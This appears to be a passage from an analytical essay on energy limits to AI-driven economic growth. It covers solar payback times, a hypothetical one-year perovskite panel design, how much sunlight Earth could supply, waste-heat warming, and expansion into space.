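The energy payback time of a power source is how long it must run to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. If all the panels' output goes into making more panels and nothing else limits production, their number can grow by at most 10% a day, doubling about once a week. In general, a payback time of T years limits the growth rate to 1/T per year. An economy that depends on these panels for energy can't keep growing faster than they do.

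Binder calculated payback times from the 2017 US tables, assuming that robots do all the work, plants run day and night, and nobody builds anything that only people need. The calculation leaves out construction delays and rising fuel costs.

| | Present mix, mostly fossil fuels | All electric, with today's solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| Payback time of electricity generation | 1 month | 1.6 years |
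| Growth rate if energy were the only limit | 9 per year | 0.64 per year |
| Growth rate of the whole economy | 1.15 per year | 0.48 per year |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 17 months |

The energy in fossil fuels is already stored in the ground. Using it only requires wells and power stations, which quickly return the energy used to build them because they take so little compared with what they deliver. Solar panels have no stored fuel to draw on, so the equipment itself has to collect all the energy.

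Switching to today's solar panels would lower the growth rate by 58%, a much bigger loss than minerals would cause over the first few doublings. If the economy made the switch over three doublings, the resource drag ν would be about 0.42 per doubling. A learning exponent φ of 1/3 could not fully offset that, so growth would slow until the switch was complete. Learning would need almost four doublings to make up for the loss, or between seven and eight if φ were 1/6.

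Binder's main estimate, a doubling time of 1.2 years, allowed for a combined loss of only about 11% from scarcer minerals and the switch from fossil fuels. The later figures suggest that the economy could double this quickly only if it kept using fossil fuels for a while or had better solar panels than today's. Binder's earlier calculations also showed that adding batteries to store energy slows growth substantially.

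### Solar panels that last a year

Much of the material in today's solar panels is there to make them last about 25 years. If the number of panels doubles every few months, a panel that lasts one year has plenty of time to produce the energy it took to build. Binder worked out how little energy it would take to build a solar power system that only had to last a year.

The panel is a plastic film slightly thinner than office paper, which robots would roll out across the ground and pin down with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so well that each layer needs to be only half a micrometre thick. The film weighs about 100 grams per square metre, around a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel. At a sunny site it would deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre. Making a square metre of film takes about 4 megajoules of energy, which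 it would generate in a little over a day.

Building the rest of the system takes more energy than making the panels. With a 1,000-kilometre power line and batteries for the night, the system needs about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. Cables, converters and pylons account for six to seven of those days, and the panels and batteries for about two each.

The factories that make the equipment also take energy to build. In a fast-growing economy most factories are new, so each has made few products over which to spread that cost. If λ is the growth rate per day, Binder's figures give

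λ(10.4 + 154λ) = 1.

The payback time is 10.4 days without the factories, and the factories add 154λ days. Solving for the growth rate λ gives about 0.054 per day, or 20 per year, which is a doubling every 13 days. Manufacturing and construction delays raise the doubling time to 16 days. Across several versions of the design, with up to 12 days of transport at each stage, it stays between about ten days and a month.

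Much of this is projection, as the next table shows.

| Part | What exists | What the design assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | Small laboratory cells that convert 28% of sunlight | Plastic film that converts about 25% and survives a year outdoors |
| Iron-air batteries | A key catalyst that has worked for hundreds of hours | The same catalyst working for a year |
| Power lines | Aluminium lines on steel pylons | Much the same |
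| Factories | Plants that are mostly up to six times as heavy for their output | Lighter plants, built in two to five weeks |

The AI model Claude estimated the weight of the factories and how long they would take to build. Binder finds that the system could double in about 32 days even with factories as heavy as today's, so these estimates matter less than the uncertainty about the panels and batteries. That uncertainty is larger because moisture damages perovskite and nobody has run such a system for a year. The design would also use up known reserves of iodine and caesium after a few doublings of the world's power supply.

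If the design worked, energy would no longer be the main limit, but the economy still wouldn't double in weeks, because it would also have to build more steel mills and machine tools. Binder finds that with 2017 methods for everything else, even free energy would raise the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year. At that rate, the economy would double in five to six months.

### How much sunlight the economy could use

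Davidson and Hadshar estimate that energy use could grow roughly 1,000- to 10,000-fold, or about 10 to 13 doublings. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that solar power on Earth could allow an increase of about 3,000-fold, or between 11 and 12 doublings.

The world now uses about 20 terawatts of energy from all sources. In *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), the physicist Tom Murphy notes that Earth absorbs 70% of the sunlight that reaches it and that land covers 28% of the globe. The next table applies these fractions and adds Binder's thin panels.

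| Energy source | Terawatts | Multiple of today's use | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight that reaches Earth | 173,000 | 8,500 | 13 |
| Sunlight that Earth absorbs | 121,000 | 5,900 | 12.5 |
| The share of that on land | 34,000 | 1,700 | 10.7 |
| Binder's panels on all land | 6,000 | 290 | 8.2 |
| Binder's panels on a tenth of the land | 600 | 29 | 4.9 |

The top of Davidson and Hadshar's range is more than all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and Forethought's 3,000-fold increase would take about a third of that sunlight. Solar panels would have to replace forests and farms and cover most of the ocean surface. The last two rows are somewhat pessimistic, because a unit of electricity can do about 2.5 times as much as a unit of energy in fuel. Allowing for this adds 1.3 doublings, so panels on all land would provide about nine and a half doublings.

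Other estimates are far lower. *Constraints on Terrestrial Solar* cites a 2020 study which found that, given payback times and land use, solar power could supply only about 34 terawatts, less than twice today's energy use. Binder's panels could produce that much on about 0.6% of the world's land, so the estimate looks too low for an economy that gave energy priority, though it may be realistic for one that kept today's panels and land rules.

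Greater efficiency could get more output from the same energy, but not much more in heavy industry. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows, so even perfect efficiency would only roughly double their output per unit of energy. Computing has much more room to improve, but those gains belong to the chip technology loop, and the chip production loop is supposed to work without them.

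### Waste heat

Nuclear power and fossil fuels don't depend on how much sunlight reaches Earth, but almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, far less than the 2.7 watts trapped by the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. But waste heat would grow in step with energy use, even if nobody emitted carbon.

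The planet loses heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms. Balbi and Lingam balance the two flows to get

ΔT/T₀ = (1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1,

where T₀ is today's average temperature of 288 kelvin, Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre, and 238 is the sunlight that Earth absorbs in the same units. The table uses their formula to find how much energy people could use before reaching several levels of warming. The consequences are the ones that Balbi and Lingam cite.

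| Warming from waste heat | Multiple of today's energy use | Doublings | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 170 | 7.4 | – |
| 6 °C | 510 | 9 | Worldwide collapse of biodiversity |
| 12 °C | 1,050 | 10 | Large areas too hot for people |
| 42 °C | 4,300 | 12 | Earth starts losing its water |

A 10,000-fold increase in energy use would warm the planet by about 80 °C. Davidson and Hadshar note that Earth would become uninhabitable if people produced much more energy than it receives from the sun. By this formula, large areas would become uninhabitable if people produced about an eighth of what Earth receives from the sun.

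Solar panels can cause less warming because they use energy that already reaches Earth. They add heat only by absorbing light that Earth would otherwise have reflected. By Balbi and Lingam's equations, perfectly black and perfectly efficient panels would add 30% as much heat as other sources for the same energy, which would allow almost two more doublings at each level of warming. Real panels have less of an advantage. If they convert only a quarter of the light, they have to absorb four times as much for the same power, which adds about 1.2 times as much heat as the electricity they supply. The table's figures are therefore roughly right for such panels too, except that solar power could never reach the last row, because even a completely black Earth would be only about 27 °C warmer.

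Balbi and Lingam checked the formula against a climate simulation of future waste heat in the United States and western Europe. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming, and the simulation gave 0.44–0.54 °C. The gap could be larger for the whole planet, because the formula leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by around 3 °C. A hundredfold increase in energy use would add the same amount of heat, but the formula gives only 1.2 °C of warming. If waste heat triggered the same feedbacks as carbon dioxide, each level of warming would arrive one or two doublings of energy use earlier.

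The ocean would delay the warming only briefly. At a thousand times today's energy use, the waste heat would be enough to warm the top 100 metres of the ocean by about 3 °C a year.

Earlier writers reached similar limits by assuming ordinary growth. Murphy calculated that if energy use kept rising at its historical pace, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in a little over 400 years, as UC San Diego Today recounts. He meant this to show that such growth must stop, not as a prediction. If the economy and its energy use doubled every year, they would reach the same point in 13 years. The economic model in *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* also allows lasting growth only if people find a way to deal with the heat.

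Machines could probably operate on a much hotter planet, so the upper end of Davidson and Hadshar's range may be physically possible with nuclear power. But people couldn't live there. If they wanted to keep the Earth habitable, 7 to 10 doublings of energy use would be a more realistic limit than 10 to 13.

### How long acceleration could last

Even 10 to 13 doublings wouldn't take long. In the next table, the first doubling takes a year in every case, and the rows with a delay use the earlier delay equation. Resource drag would lengthen these times.

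| Learning exponent and delay | Time for 10 doublings | Length of the 10th | Time for 13 doublings | Length of the 13th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 10 years | 12 months | 13 years | 12 months |
| φ = 1/6, no delay | 6.3 years | 4 months | 7.1 years | 3 months |
| φ = 1/6, half-year delay | 7.2 years | 6 months | 8.5 years | 5 months |
| φ = 1/3, no delay | 4.4 years | 6–7 weeks | 4.6 years | 3 weeks |
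| φ = 1/3, half-year delay | 5.6 years | 3–4 months | 6.3 years | 2–3 months |

If φ is 1/3 and there are no delays, the economy grows a thousandfold in less than four and a half years, and its last doubling is eight times as fast as its first. By then it would be close to the limits of its energy supply, and growth would slow as it approached them, because the best sites would already have solar panels and each new power station would add to the waste heat.

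The uncertainty about the limit affects the economy's final size much more than how long growth lasts. Raising the limit from 10 doublings to 13 makes the final economy eight times as large, but in the fastest case it extends growth by only about three months.

Chips could double more often than the economy, because AI could take a larger share of the electricity. The 3,000-fold increase in energy is only part of the five orders of magnitude that Forethought allows for chip production. The rest comes from raising AI's share of electricity a hundredfold, from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%, which would take between six and seven doublings. AI's share has probably risen since Forethought made its estimate. If a third of data-centre electricity now goes to AI, for example, its share is already close to 0.6% and could double only about four to six more times before reaching 10–30%.

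If Earth's energy use could double only seven to ten times, chip production could double about 11 to 16 times in total. That is an increase of between three and five orders of magnitude, or between one and two jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### Expansion into space

The sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. Forethought allows nine further orders of magnitude for space, which is about 30 more doublings. Sending the energy to Earth would not avoid the heat problem, because extra power from space would warm the planet like any other outside source, as Balbi and Lingam point out. The factories and data centres would therefore have to be in space too, though the data centres could send their results back by radio or laser.

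Data centres in space would still have to get rid of their heat. At 27 °C, each square metre of a flat radiator gives off about 900 watts from its two sides, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need a radiator of more than a square kilometre. Space has room for this, but the radiators would add to the material and energy needed to build each new data centre. Journeys between planets also take months, so equipment would spend longer in transit than it does on Earth unless each settlement could make nearly everything it needed.

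Expansion into space would also have to start well before growth on Earth slowed. If industry in space began with a millionth of Earth's energy use, it would need about 20 doublings to catch up. At three months per doubling, that would take five years.
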